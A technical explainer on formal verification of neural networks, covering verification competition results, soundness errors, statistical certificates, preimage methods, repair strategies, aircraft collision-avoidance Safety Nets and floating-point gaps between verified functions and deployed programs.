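If δ = 1, the constraints force h = z, and if δ = 0, they force h = 0. The solver finds that the largest y in the example is 1, which settles both properties. If δ can take fractional values, the largest possible h₁ is (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, the same upper line as in CROWN. The two approaches therefore start from similar bounds and differ mainly in how they then split the problem. α,β-CROWN uses a mixed-integer formulation for smaller networks.

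### What NP-completeness means in practice

Katz and colleagues proved the NP-completeness result mentioned earlier by translating from 3-SAT. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses with three parts each. Their translation turns any 3-SAT formula into a property of a ReLU network of similar size. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT formula quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that any method can do that.

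The SAT ReLU benchmark in the verification competition uses this kind of translation. Kaulen and colleagues describe 100 random formulas with 2 to 100 variables, each turned into a network with one hidden layer. The largest network has about 35,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards. In the 2025 round, PyRAT found all 50 counterexamples but proved only 9 of the 50 properties that hold, while three other tools solved all 100 problems.

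The worst case is far from typical, though. The 300 hidden units of an ACAS Xu network allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of sides. Yet in 2025, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems in less than two minutes each. They could skip most combinations because a unit that stays on one side of its bend over the whole input set doesn't need to be split.

The difficulty of verification depends on both the function a network computes and how its weights represent it. Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same outputs but more of its units cross their bends within the input set. α,β-CROWN solved 77.7% of the 220 problems in a benchmark that mixes such rewrites with their originals. An engineer can't reliably predict the running time from the network's size and has to run the verifier to find out. Allowing more time may not help much, since ten more units to split can multiply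 the number of cases by about a thousand.

### What current tools can verify

Seven tools completed the 2025 competition. The organisers let each team choose among equally priced cloud computers, with or without a GPU, and capped the combined time limits of each benchmark (a group of related problems) at six hours. The best tool on each benchmark received 100 points, so a benchmark with 12 problems counted as much as one with 1,080. α,β-CROWN came first with 1,566.9 of 1,600 points, followed by NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4.

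The table gives the share of problems that these three tools solved, including both proofs and counterexamples.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values | Problems | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Text filter | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% | 99.1% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 64.5% | 56.0% | 43.0% |
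| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 87.5% | 76.5% | 51.5% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 62.5% | 33.5% | 41.5% |
| VGGNet16 images | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% | no result | 77.8% |
| Object detection | reduced YOLOv2 | 8,112 | 72 | 84.7% | 72.2% | 55.6% |

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network has about two thousand times as many parameters as the vision transformers, and α,β-CROWN solved every verification problem for that network, though some of them allow only a single pixel to change. The transformers contain operations that are harder to bound tightly than ReLU. In the object-detection benchmark, the network must still detect the same object, with at least one correctly labelled box, under any small change to the image. This is a much weaker requirement than detecting every pedestrian.

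These shares don't transfer directly to someone else's network. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks leave out images that a simple method could verify, which makes the results look worse than they would on ordinary images. On the other hand, most teams may tune their tools to the benchmarks, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed four of the seven in the table. NeuralSAT's developers say it needs no tuning, so its column may be closer to what a newcomer would get.

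The organisers presented the 2026 results in Lisbon on 24 July. α,β-CROWN won, as it has every year since 2021, followed by a new tool called Vibecheck, then PyRAT and NeuralSAT. The best result in the main track was 94% of problems solved, which isn't comparable with the previous year's 95% because the benchmarks changed. Ladner and colleagues list 24 in the 2026 main track, up from 16, and the additions include the vision transformers and the object detector. The text filter, which has 4,000 parameters, also supplied 40% of the main-track problems in 2025 and 32% in 2026, so any overall share mostly reflects easy cases.

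The additions in 2026 include six image classifiers that their developer had trained to be verifiable. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each classifier, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image, and 5% of the 60,000 runs timed out. The worst of the six classifies 85% of the images correctly. The verifier proved that 60.3% keep their correct label when every pixel changes by up to 2/255, and it timed out on another 14.3%, so the true share could be between 60.3% and 74.6%. For two networks trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the verifier timed out on only 1.3% of images, but those networks classify just 57% correctly. Training can therefore make a network easier to verify, but the loss of accuracy may be too large for the application.

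### When "holds" is wrong

A sound method can still produce a wrong "holds", because the verifier is software and can have errors. For example, it may parse the property incorrectly. The first version of the VNN-LIB format had no standard parser, so every team wrote its own, and the tools accepted slightly different syntax. The organisers introduced a second version in 2026 with a formal grammar and ready-made parsers.

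Rounding and programming errors can also make a verifier's result wrong. Many tools compute their bounds with 32-bit numbers, which carry about seven significant digits, so an upper bound slightly above the limit may round down to it. A careful tool rounds every upper bound up and every lower bound down. PyRAT's developers claim that it is sound in this way when it runs on an ordinary processor. Rounding in the deployed network is a separate problem. As an example of a programming error, a late bug in Agate, a new tool in 2026, made its counterexamples invalid. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. Its second place is good evidence that it is fast and can handle many problems, but doesn't show that its code is correct.

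The 2025 results include such errors, but counting them was hard because some counterexamples broke the property on the computer that found them and narrowly failed to do so on the organisers' computer. Kaulen and colleagues counted incorrect results twice, once strictly and once accepting counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth. Both counts include "violated" answers that came without a valid counterexample.

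| Tool | Incorrect, strict count | Incorrect, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |

Almost all of SobolBox's errors come from the text filter, where, with the tolerance, the organisers counted 413 of its proofs as correct and 403 of its results as incorrect. SobolBox's author acknowledges that its method is unsound. The error rate near one half shows that a "holds" from such a method is little evidence that the property is true, even on a network with 30 inputs.

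The stricter count is less clearly wrong. Ladner and colleagues point out that loosening a constraint changes the problem, so a tool could correctly prove the original property and still lose points because of a counterexample that violates only the loosened version. In 2026 they required counterexamples to satisfy the input ranges exactly. A counterexample that missed the output condition by up to 10⁻⁴ still earned points but no longer counted as proof that another tool was wrong. This is fairer to tools whose proofs are correct, but it also lets some wrong proofs go unpenalized.

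**Problems with known answers.** Testing verifiers on properties whose status is known in advance avoids this problem. SoundnessBench does so with networks that contain counterexamples hidden where gradient searches rarely find them. All 50 of its properties in 2025 were false. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for all of them. NeuralSAT found counterexamples for 30 and claimed that 12 of the others hold, while CORA found none and claimed that 18 hold. The strict count included all 30 of these false claims as correct proofs, and they account for the entire difference between the two counts for both tools.

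The α,β-CROWN team built SoundnessBench, and every property was listed as false in its 2025 description, so a perfect score for that team is less impressive than it looks. In the 2026 version, only some of the properties are described as having hidden counterexamples. SAT ReLU is a useful complement because half of its properties hold and half don't, and its author knows which from the formulas. SobolBox gave 33 incorrect results on it. Benchmarks that exclude images with counterexamples, such as the one for vision transformers, can hardly expose an unsound tool, because a program that always printed "unsat" would score very well on them.

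Engineers can run the same kind of test on their own network. They feed it an input from the input set, note the output, and set the limit slightly below that value. In the example, the input (0.9, 0.05) gives y = 0.85, so "y ≤ 0.84" is false. If the verifier prints "unsat", something is wrong with the tool or the files. The verifier ACT includes a related check that runs the network on sample inputs and confirms that the values lie within the computed bounds.

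**Agreement between tools.** On ACAS Xu, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum each reported 139 properties that hold and 47 that don't, with no contradictions. This is good evidence that the results are correct, particularly because nnenum runs on an ordinary processor and represents sets of values differently. Agreement is weaker evidence when the tools share code or methods. SuperSimple uses the same bound-computing library as α,β-CROWN, and Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on GPU-based linear bounds with branch and bound. Agreement also can't reveal a mistake in the specification, because every tool checks the same property.

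A verifier can output a proof certificate, which a much smaller program can check. For y ≤ 1, the certificate would list the two cases x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₂ ≥ x₁. For the first, it would give y = x₁ − x₂ and derive y ≤ 1 by adding x₁ ≤ 1 and −x₂ ≤ 0. The checker confirms that the cases cover all inputs and that each sum is correct. It needs no search, so its code can be short enough for people to inspect. If a bug in the verifier produces an invalid proof, the checker rejects the certificate, which prevents a wrong verdict.

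The competition doesn't yet require certificates, and a real one may have to cover a very large number of cases. Solvers for propositional logic give some idea of how much certificates could reduce performance. The team at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, KIT (2026), entered a version of its parallel solver that checks its proofs as it runs. The team reports much weaker performance but extremely high confidence in the results. This version also used a different underlying solver, so proof checking may explain only part of the drop in performance. For a safety decision, the added confidence is probably worth the weaker performance, at least for the few properties that matter most.

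### Networks too large to verify whole

VGGNet16, with 138 million parameters, is about the largest network attempted in the competition. Modern language and vision models can have thousands of times as many parameters, and the inputs that matter for them are harder to describe than a small change to a picture. Researchers have tried to extend verification by using more hardware, verifying only part of the system, or accepting a statistical guarantee.

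A verifier must keep the network's weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds it computes in memory. For one layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units, the weights alone take about 4 gigabytes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques for training large models to split this load across two GPUs.

The first divides both the weights and the calculation. It cut peak memory on such a network from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes per GPU. For deeper networks, however, it uses plain intervals for some of the inner layers, which loosens the bounds. They differed from the single-GPU bounds by about 4 to 6 on a four-layer network and by more than 700 on a six-layer one. The bounds are still sound, but bounds that loose are unlikely to prove anything useful.

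The second technique stores the weights in pieces and assembles one full layer at a time. The bounds are identical to the last bit, and peak memory falls by 34% to 39% on wide networks. The researchers used it to complete a proof for one of the CIFAR-100 networks. A "holds" result still covers the whole network and means the same as it would on a single GPU. But extra memory doesn't reduce the number of cases to split. In branch and bound, the slopes stored for each unit became the new bottleneck, because neither technique divides them. This helps with networks somewhat larger than today's benchmarks, but a language model remains far out of reach.

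**A small part of a robot's controller.** *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) divides a robot's controller in two. A large pretrained model condenses camera images and instructions in ordinary language into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small network with two layers of 32 units takes this list and readings from simple safety sensors, and it alone selects the action. In the paper's indoor navigation task, the sensor readings are 11 laser distance measurements across the robot's front, and the list has 12 or 16 numbers, depending on the large model.

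The researchers verify only the small network. The property they check is that, for given sensor readings, the network avoids unsafe actions whatever values the list contains. If the property holds, a misread instruction or hallucinated object in the large model cannot make the small network choose an action it forbids. This is a clever way to get a guarantee about a system with an unverifiable component, and it should work wherever safety depends on a few measurable quantities.

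The guarantee is weaker than the word "certified" suggests. The tool, ε-ProVe, searches for boxes of inputs on which the network is safe and relies partly on random sampling. Its result is that, with a chosen probability, at most a share ρ of the certified volume breaks the property. Corsi and colleagues derive that the robot's violation rate is then at most

ρ × d × V,

where V is the certified share of the input volume and d measures how strongly the robot's real inputs concentrate in any one place, with d = 1 if they are spread evenly. A shield, a component that replaces unsafe actions, handles inputs outside the certified boxes. Suppose ρ is 0.1% and V is 90%. With evenly spread inputs, at most 0.09% of them lead to a violation. If the robot spends much of its time in situations that make up a tiny part of the volume, d might be 1,000, and the bound rises to 90%, which is no use to anyone.

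The proof also depends on the sensors. Eleven evenly spaced rays over 180 degrees are 18 degrees apart, so at a distance of 3 metres the gap between neighbouring rays is over 90 centimetres, wide enough to hide a chair leg. A property over laser distances also can't express a rule such as "do not take the medicine from the wrong shelf". In the experiments, the small network with the shield had no safety violations, and the indoor controller also worked on a physical robot without retraining. These test results support the design but don't strengthen the proof.

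**A text filter.** The competition's text benchmark consists of two small classifiers that could screen messages before they reach a chatbot. One detects when a user asks whether the chatbot is human, and the other detects medical questions. A large pretrained model first converts each sentence into an embedding, a list of 30 numbers that represents its meaning. Each classifier has only 128 hidden units.

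The benchmark's proposers wrote each property by taking a sentence that the filter should catch and producing variants with typing errors, changed words and complete rephrasings. They computed the variants' embeddings and drew the smallest box around them. The property requires the classifier to catch every point in the box. In 2025 α,β-CROWN proved this for 433 of the 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 647, even though the proposers had trained the classifiers against such failures.

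A "holds" result covers every variant in the list and anything else whose embedding falls in the same box, but not a new rephrasing whose embedding falls outside it. Nobody has verified the model that computes the embeddings, so there is no guarantee about where a given sentence will land. Failures are hard to interpret because most points in a box probably correspond to no sentence at all. Even a perfect filter would guarantee nothing about the chatbot's answers, because it only determines which messages reach the chatbot.

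**Statistical certificates.** Conformal prediction gives a probabilistic guarantee rather than a certain one. It only requires running the network, so the network's size is much less of an obstacle. In its simplest form, an engineer draws n inputs at random from the input set and records the largest output. If the engineer draws one more input in the same way, each of the n + 1 outputs is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance that the new output exceeds the recorded maximum is at most 1/(n + 1), or 0.1% for 999 draws.

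In the two-input example, the output exceeds 0.98 on only 0.04% of the square. If an engineer draws 999 inputs evenly from the square, there is a 67% chance that none of them produce such an output. If none do, the engineer has a correct statistical certificate that the next output will stay below 0.98 with 99.9% probability, but a verifier would immediately refute y ≤ 0.98 with the input (1, 0). The certificate applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the sample, so it offers no protection against an attacker who looks for bad inputs or against conditions in which rare inputs become common. The 99.9% is also an average over all the samples the engineer might have drawn, so the probability can be lower for an unlucky sample.

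NNV and its successor n2v, both from Vanderbilt University, include conformal methods for large networks, and NNV's developers state that these give only probabilistic guarantees. The competition counts results from these methods the same as proofs. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark in 2025, NNV reported that 190 of the 200 properties hold, almost twice as many as α,β-CROWN, which found counterexamples to 29. The two tools must therefore disagree on at least 19 properties, which is also the number of NNV's results that the organisers rejected once they allowed the tolerance. Kaulen and colleagues don't identify which of NNV's verdicts came from the conformal method, so the cause could also be a bug. Anyone who gets a "holds" verdict from such a tool should find out which method produced it.

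## What to do with each verdict

After each verdict, the engineer has to decide which inputs the network may handle. The choices differ for "holds", "violated" and "unknown".

### Holds

When a sound verifier returns "holds", the engineer can rely on the output constraint for every input in the input set. The proof also covers any subset of those inputs and any looser limit. For the network from the previous section, whose output is y = |x₁ − x₂|, the proof of y ≤ 1 on the unit square also shows that y ≤ 1.2 when both inputs lie between 0.1 and 0.9. The proof does not cover inputs outside the square, such as (3, 0), where the output is 3.

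Engineers can combine proofs, but the combined result covers only inputs that at least one of the proofs covered. For example, the property y ≤ 0.5 holds when both inputs are between 0 and 0.5, and also when both are between 0.5 and 1. Merging the ranges separately for each input gives the whole unit square, which includes points that neither proof covered, such as (1, 0), where the property fails.

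Keeping a separate verified domain for each hazard also helps. Property 1 of the ACAS Xu networks limits one score when the intruder is distant and slow, but it doesn't restrict which way the aircraft turns. A team can therefore have a proof about one hazard and no evidence about another for the same inputs.

### Judging a counterexample

After a "violated" verdict, the engineer has an input to examine and needs to know whether it can occur, whether the output would do harm, and how many other inputs fail.

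If a counterexample's input is physically impossible, the input set needs another condition. If its output is harmless, as with property 2 of the ACAS Xu networks, the constraint is too strict. Either way, the engineer corrects the property and runs the verifier again. The engineer should also record the reason for each change, because a team that loosens its properties whenever they fail will eventually get "holds" for any network.

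The same counterexample can come from a small failing region or a large one. In the two-input network, y ≤ 0.8 fails in two corners of the unit square, near (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each failing corner is a triangle with two sides of length 0.2 and an area of 0.02, so the violation rate is 4%. The property y ≤ 0.1 fails on 81% of the square. A verifier could return (1, 0) as the counterexample to both properties.

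### Measuring how much fails

Marzari and colleagues call the task of counting all violations #DNN-Verification. To make the count finite, they round the inputs to a fixed number of decimal places. The violation rate is the number of violations divided by the number of inputs in the set.

Counting violations is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. The proof reuses the translation from 3-SAT. Each satisfying assignment becomes exactly one violation, so a program that counts violations also counts satisfying assignments.

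The exact method uses an ordinary verifier to check whether each box of inputs contains any input that breaks the constraint and any that satisfies it. If a box contains both, it is mixed, and the method halves it and repeats the checks on each half. For the constraint y ≤ 0.8, once the unit square has been cut into 16 smaller squares, 14 contain no violations and the two at the failing corners are mixed. With 256 squares, 236 are free of violations, 6 fail completely and 14 are mixed, so the violation rate lies between 2.3% and 7.8%. Because the boundary of the failing region is diagonal, boxes never match it exactly, and the method stops only when it reaches the rounding step. With steps of 0.01, it counts 420 violations among 10,201 points, or 4.1%.

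Exact counting quickly becomes impractical. It took more than three hours for each of three small networks with two inputs and failed to finish within 24 hours on networks with five or ten inputs. Marzari and colleagues therefore developed an approximate method, CountingProVe. It samples violations, splits one input range so that about half of them fall on each side, and keeps one side at random. After many splits, the remaining box is small enough to count exactly, and the method scales that count up to the whole input set.

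CountingProVe lowers each estimate slightly, to an average of 98.6% of the true rate. A single estimate may still be far too high, so the method takes the lowest of 350 estimates. The probability that all 350 are too high is at most 0.8%, so the lowest is a lower limit on the violation rate with 99% confidence. Counting the safe inputs in the same way gives an upper limit.

For property 2 on ACAS Xu network 2_7, the limits on the share of inputs that violate the property were 2.35% and 5.22%. Computing these limits took about four hours per network. Marzari and colleagues propose using such results to choose the safest of several networks, but all 34 intervals they publish for property 2 include 2.4%, so the intervals can't show that any of these networks is safer than another. The 34 networks include 3_3, for which a complete verifier proved that the property holds.

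Random sampling estimates the violation rate much faster and more precisely than CountingProVe. On network 2_1, CountingProVe took 246 minutes to place the rate between 0.45% and 5.01%. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, ran the same network on a million random inputs in 0.6 seconds and found a rate of 0.75%, with a sampling error of about 0.02 percentage points. But sampling can't establish that the rate is zero. Both methods treat all inputs as equally likely, so estimating how often the network will fail in use requires weighting inputs by how often they occur.

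### Finding where it fails

An engineer who wants to avoid the failures needs to know where they occur as well as their volume. The preimage of the output constraint is the set of all inputs that produce an acceptable output. For y ≤ 0.8, the preimage is the diagonal band of the unit square in which x₁ and x₂ differ by at most 0.8.

*Using Quantifier Elimination to Enhance the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks* (Ren, Chandrasekar and Murugesan, 2019) was an early attempt to derive exact regions of this kind, with ACAS Xu as the test case. Quantifier elimination is an algebraic technique for removing variables from a formula, such as reducing "there is an x for which y > x²" to "y > 0". The available solvers could not process a whole network at once, so Ren and colleagues worked through it layer by layer. Later methods compute only part of the preimage, or allow a small error.

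**Regions with a proof.** *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) describes PREMAP2, a tool that uses linear bounds to find regions in which every input satisfies the constraint. On the whole unit square, the best upper bound is y ≤ 1, which doesn't prove y ≤ 0.8. The tool then splits the problem at the bend of a hidden unit. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, the output is exactly x₁ − x₂, so the tool can certify every input there for which x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0.8. Together with the mirror-image region, this covers the entire 96% of the square on which the property holds.

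**Regions with a statistical guarantee.** ε-ProVe, the tool used for the robot controller in the previous section, tests each box on 3,500 random inputs. It lists the box as safe if all of them satisfy the constraint, lists it as unsafe if all of them fail, and otherwise halves it. A box in which more than 0.5% of the volume fails has less than a 1 in 40 million chance of being listed as safe. For property 2 on network 2_1, ε-ProVe found 2,462 safe boxes in 27 seconds. They cover 97.47% of the input set, while sampling suggests that 99.25% is safe.

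A "safe" box may still contain violations, just as the statistical certificate for y ≤ 0.98 in the previous section did not rule them out. An engineer who needs certainty can run a sound verifier on each box.

The number of boxes then matters a great deal. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) introduces RF-ProVe, a method designed to produce fewer of them. It runs the network on 20,000 random inputs and trains many small decision trees to separate the inputs that give acceptable outputs from those that don't. Each tree divides the input set into boxes. RF-ProVe keeps the boxes that appear free of failures, tests most of them on fresh random inputs, and discards any in which an input fails. The table gives the number of regions, the share of the preimage they cover, and the running time. The target was 90% coverage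 for the first and last tasks and 75% for the other two.

| Task | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical collision avoidance (VCAS) | 15 regions, 90.8%, 13 s | 122 regions, 90.5%, 0.7 s | 15 regions, 90.5%, 0.3 s |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 66 regions, 75.5%, 32 s | 72 regions, 76.5%, 2 s | 22 regions, 76.8%, 4.5 s |
| Landing a spacecraft | 97 regions, 75.1%, 85 s | 440 regions, 76.5%, 12 s | 42 regions, 75.6%, 59 s |
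| Joining an aircraft formation | 1,002 regions, 78.7%, 656 s | 4,929 regions, 85.0%, 260 s | 136 regions, 90.1%, 66 s |

On the formation task, a verifier with the competition's limit of 116 seconds per problem could check the 136 boxes from RF-ProVe in under four and a half hours, but the 4,929 boxes from ε-ProVe could take more than six days. On the landing task, the fresh tests reduced the share of RF-ProVe's returned volume that was wrong from 3.5% to 0.3%. RF-ProVe skips these tests for boxes that already contain enough of the original inputs. I would trust those boxes less, because the trees set their edges to fit those same inputs.

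PREMAP takes longer but gives a stronger result, because its regions are proven to contain no violations. The comparison also uses the original PREMAP rather than PREMAP2, which Björklund and colleagues report is at least ten times faster on control tasks. If that speedup holds for the formation task, PREMAP2 would take about as long as RF-ProVe while still providing proofs.

### Retraining, repairing, restricting or rejecting

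**Retraining** makes sense when the network is wrong over a sizeable region of inputs. The engineer adds inputs from that region, with correct outputs, to the training data and trains again. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) applies this idea to networks that indicate which states of a controlled system are safe. The method lists regions where the required conditions fail and uses them to guide further training. The list provides no guarantee, so a verifier has to check the retrained network.

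Retraining can change every weight, so none of the earlier verdicts apply to the retrained network, even those on properties unrelated to the failure. Repeating the verification may not take long. The 186 ACAS Xu problems, for example, take at most six hours at 116 seconds each. If the proofs took weeks, the engineer should look for a smaller change before retraining.

**Repair** changes the network's outputs only where they are wrong. In the two-input example, an engineer can add one more ReLU and compute

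y′ = 0.8 − ReLU(0.8 − y).

The new network outputs y′ = y if y is at most 0.8, and y′ = 0.8 otherwise. It satisfies the property everywhere and gives the old output on 96% of the square. But the property only requires an output of at most 0.8, and the correct output at (1, 0) might be 0.3. The same problem arises if an engineer blocks the clear-of-conflict advisory in an ACAS Xu network, because the next-best advisory could be a turn towards the intruder. A repair needs a property that describes the right output, or at least excludes other harmful outputs.

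**Restricting the domain** means keeping the network unchanged but not using it where it fails. If both inputs stay between 0.1 and 0.9, they differ by at most 0.8, so y ≤ 0.8 holds. This restriction is easy to state and check, but it excludes 36% of the square to avoid failures on 4%. Excluding only the two corner squares with sides of 0.2 removes 8%. Excluding only inputs that differ by more than 0.8 removes no usable inputs, but it requires a rule that involves both inputs.

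In practice, the simplest restriction may be best, even if it excludes more inputs than necessary. Pilots can follow a speed limit, and a speed limit also made a proof possible for the ACAS Xu networks in flight. A computer can check a list of 2,462 boxes in five dimensions, but no pilot could follow one. Either kind of restriction protects the system only if something prevents the excluded inputs from occurring, or detects them and hands control to a fallback.

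**Rejection** is the right choice when the failures are harmful and occur on inputs the system has to handle. A violation rate of 4% would not justify deployment if most real inputs were close to (1, 0). Excluding that corner from the allowed inputs would make the property hold, but the network could then not be used on most real inputs.

### Unknown

After an "unknown" verdict, the network is no more approved for use than if nobody had run the verifier, even if it searched for a counterexample and found none.

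The easiest response is to allow more time or try another tool, though more time may not be enough. A tool that usually ranks lower may still do better on a particular network, as PyRAT did against NeuralSAT on the vision transformers.

Dividing the input set often achieves more than a longer run. Suppose a tool uses only interval bounds and doesn't search for counterexamples. It computes an upper bound of 2 for y on the unit square, so its verdict on y ≤ 0.8 is "unknown". The engineer then divides the square into 16 parts and runs the tool on each, and the tool proves the property on 14 of them. The engineer can rely on those 14 results immediately, even if the other two stay unknown. A longer run on the whole square gives no partial result unless the tool reports the cases it has finished.

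This works only when the network has few inputs. For an image, the engineer may have to choose a smaller input set from the start, such as one that allows only weaker changes to the picture.

The remaining option is to treat the undecided region as unsafe and use a fallback there. This is always possible and needs no further proof about the network. However, the fallback also takes over on inputs the network would have handled correctly, so this option suits small undecided regions better than large ones. The fallback itself must also be acceptable.

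### Safety Nets

A *Safety Net* applies this policy to aircraft collision avoidance. The designers train a neural network to reproduce a complete reference table of advisories. They then store only the entries that the network gets wrong in a small lookup table, which overrides the network in those cases.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier version from 2021 that used verifiers to find the disagreements. Its designers divided part of the ACAS Xu input domain into 304,000 three-dimensional boxes. For each box, a fast verifier tried to prove that the network's advisories matched the reference table, and two slower ones, including Reluplex, took over where it failed. If none of them could prove agreement, the designers gave the box to the lookup table, so they treated "unknown" the same as "violated". The guarantee covered every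 input in the boxes, but only for one pair of aircraft speeds and with no time left before the aircraft lost vertical separation.

The 2026 version, from the German Aerospace Center, replaces the proofs with exhaustive testing. Christensen and colleagues ran the HCAS and VCAS networks on every grid point in the reference tables and stored every case where a network's output differed from its table.

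| | HCAS (horizontal) | VCAS (vertical) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average agreement with the reference table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the stored disagreements | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

After this step, the combined system agrees with the reference table at every grid point, however poor the network is, though a worse network makes the stored table larger. The combined system takes 20 to 46 microseconds per advisory on an ordinary processor, and the aircraft needs only one advisory per second.

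Christensen and colleagues compare the totals with the 4 GiB or more that ACAS X needs as a plain table, a reduction by a factor of about 860 for HCAS and 18 for VCAS. This comparison overstates the benefit because HCAS and VCAS are much smaller prototypes. A plain table with a one-byte advisory for each of HCAS's 2.15 million grid points would need about 2 MiB, less than half the size of the Safety Net. The same kind of table for VCAS would need about 35 MiB. Christensen and colleagues estimate that better encoding would shrink the VCAS Safety Net to 20 MiB, but a plain table can also pack its entries more tightly. The network may become worthwhile at full scale, where they estimate 1.2 billion points for each horizontal network, but nobody has yet shown that it would still agree with the table as often.

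**Inputs between grid points.** Real measurements rarely fall exactly on a grid point, so the 2026 system moves each input to the nearest one before running the network. The network's behaviour between grid points therefore doesn't matter. However, the exhaustive test doesn't check whether the advisory for the nearest point also suits the real situation.

The HCAS grid has a point every 9 degrees of direction, so rounding can change the intruder's direction by up to 4.5 degrees. At 11,000 feet, a 4.5-degree change moves the intruder more than 800 feet to one side. The grid is also coarse at long range, with no points between 48,000 and 56,000 feet. Both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, about 118 knots, while the standards for the real system cover speeds up to 600 knots. The original tables reduced the rounding problem by interpolating the scores between neighbouring points, but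 the 2026 version does not interpolate. Christensen and colleagues leave a guarantee for continuous ranges to future work.

The 2021 approach is better in this respect because a proof over a box includes the inputs between its corners. Exhaustive testing is simpler and doesn't require trusting a verifier, so it would be the better choice for a system whose inputs really are discrete, such as switch positions.

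**Errors in the reference table.** Christensen and colleagues describe the outputs as 100% correct over the grid, meaning that the outputs match the reference table. But the table might advise a left turn at some point where only a right turn is safe. If the network has learned the same mistake, the test finds no disagreement. If the network happens to advise a right turn, the test records an error, and the Safety Net replaces the safe advisory with the table's unsafe one. The method therefore preserves every mistake in the table, so the engineers need separate evidence that the table is right. They can begin by checking its advisories against properties derived from hazards, and for HCAS a computer can do this at all 2.15 million points.

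## Checking that the proof covers the program that will run

The verdicts so far apply to the network as a mathematical function. The aircraft or car runs a program that engineers derive from that function by exporting, compiling and often compressing it, and this program can give different outputs. Researchers call the difference the implementation gap. Murray (2026) reports in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that most verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum, assume that the network computes with exact real numbers, which no ordinary processor does. An engineer therefore has to find out how much the program's outputs can differ from the function's, and whether the proof allows for that difference.

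### What can change on the way to the device

Engineers usually train a network in a framework such as PyTorch, export it to an ONNX file, and compile the file for the device. In *TORCHLEAN*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) point out that mistakes at these steps often produce a program that runs without an error message but computes the wrong function.

In the training framework, code outside the network prepares its inputs. For the ACAS Xu benchmark networks, this code subtracts 19,791 feet from the distance to the intruder aircraft and divides the result by 60,261 feet. The verifier starts from the scaled values, so its proof doesn't cover a mistake in the scaling. Some layers also work differently during training than in use, so an engineer who exports the network in training mode gives the verifier the wrong function.

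Some exporters run the program once on an example input and record the operations it performs. Suppose a programmer computes the two-input network's output, y = |x₁ − x₂|, with a branch that returns x₁ − x₂ if x₁ is larger and x₂ − x₁ otherwise. An export with the example input (0.9, 0.2) records only the first formula. At (0.2, 0.9), the original program returns 0.7 but the exported network returns −0.7, so the property y ≥ 0 holds for the program but not for the exported network. Results can also differ because ONNX publishes its operators in numbered sets, and a tool may use a different set from the one specified in the file.

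The shape of the data can also hide an error. The last step of a network usually adds a separate constant to each score. If a program handles five ACAS Xu encounters at once, the scores form a table with five rows and five columns, and a program that adds the constants along the wrong dimension still runs. All five scores of an encounter then get the same constant, so the constants no longer affect which advisory the program selects. With six encounters, the sizes wouldn't match and the program would stop with an error, but a test that uses only batches of five wouldn't trigger it.

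The compiler then merges steps, rearranges them, and picks a library routine for each. The ONNX format doesn't prescribe the order of arithmetic operations (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025, *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*). Two correct compilers can therefore produce programs that give different results from the same ONNX file.

### Precision and order of operations

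Most programs use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits and double precision keeps 53. Consider the sum

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴.

The first addition gives 16,777,217, which needs 25 binary digits. A single-precision program rounds it to 16,777,216, so the result after the subtraction is 0. In double precision the result is 1. The single-precision program also gets 1 if it subtracts before adding the 1. The answer therefore depends on both the precision and the order of operations, and every unit in a network adds up many products.

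Rounding can make a program violate a property that holds for the mathematical function it implements. SoftSign, which some networks use in place of ReLU, computes x/(1 + |x|) and always rises as x rises. Manino and colleagues show that in single precision it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x. A correct proof that the function never decreases would therefore not hold for the program.

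Rounding can also push an input out of the verified domain. Property 3 of the ACAS Xu networks covers headings up to π, but the nearest single-precision number to π is about 9 × 10⁻⁸ larger. The stored heading of an intruder flying exactly head-on can therefore fall just outside the range. Extending each range slightly past its limit before running the verifier fixes this.

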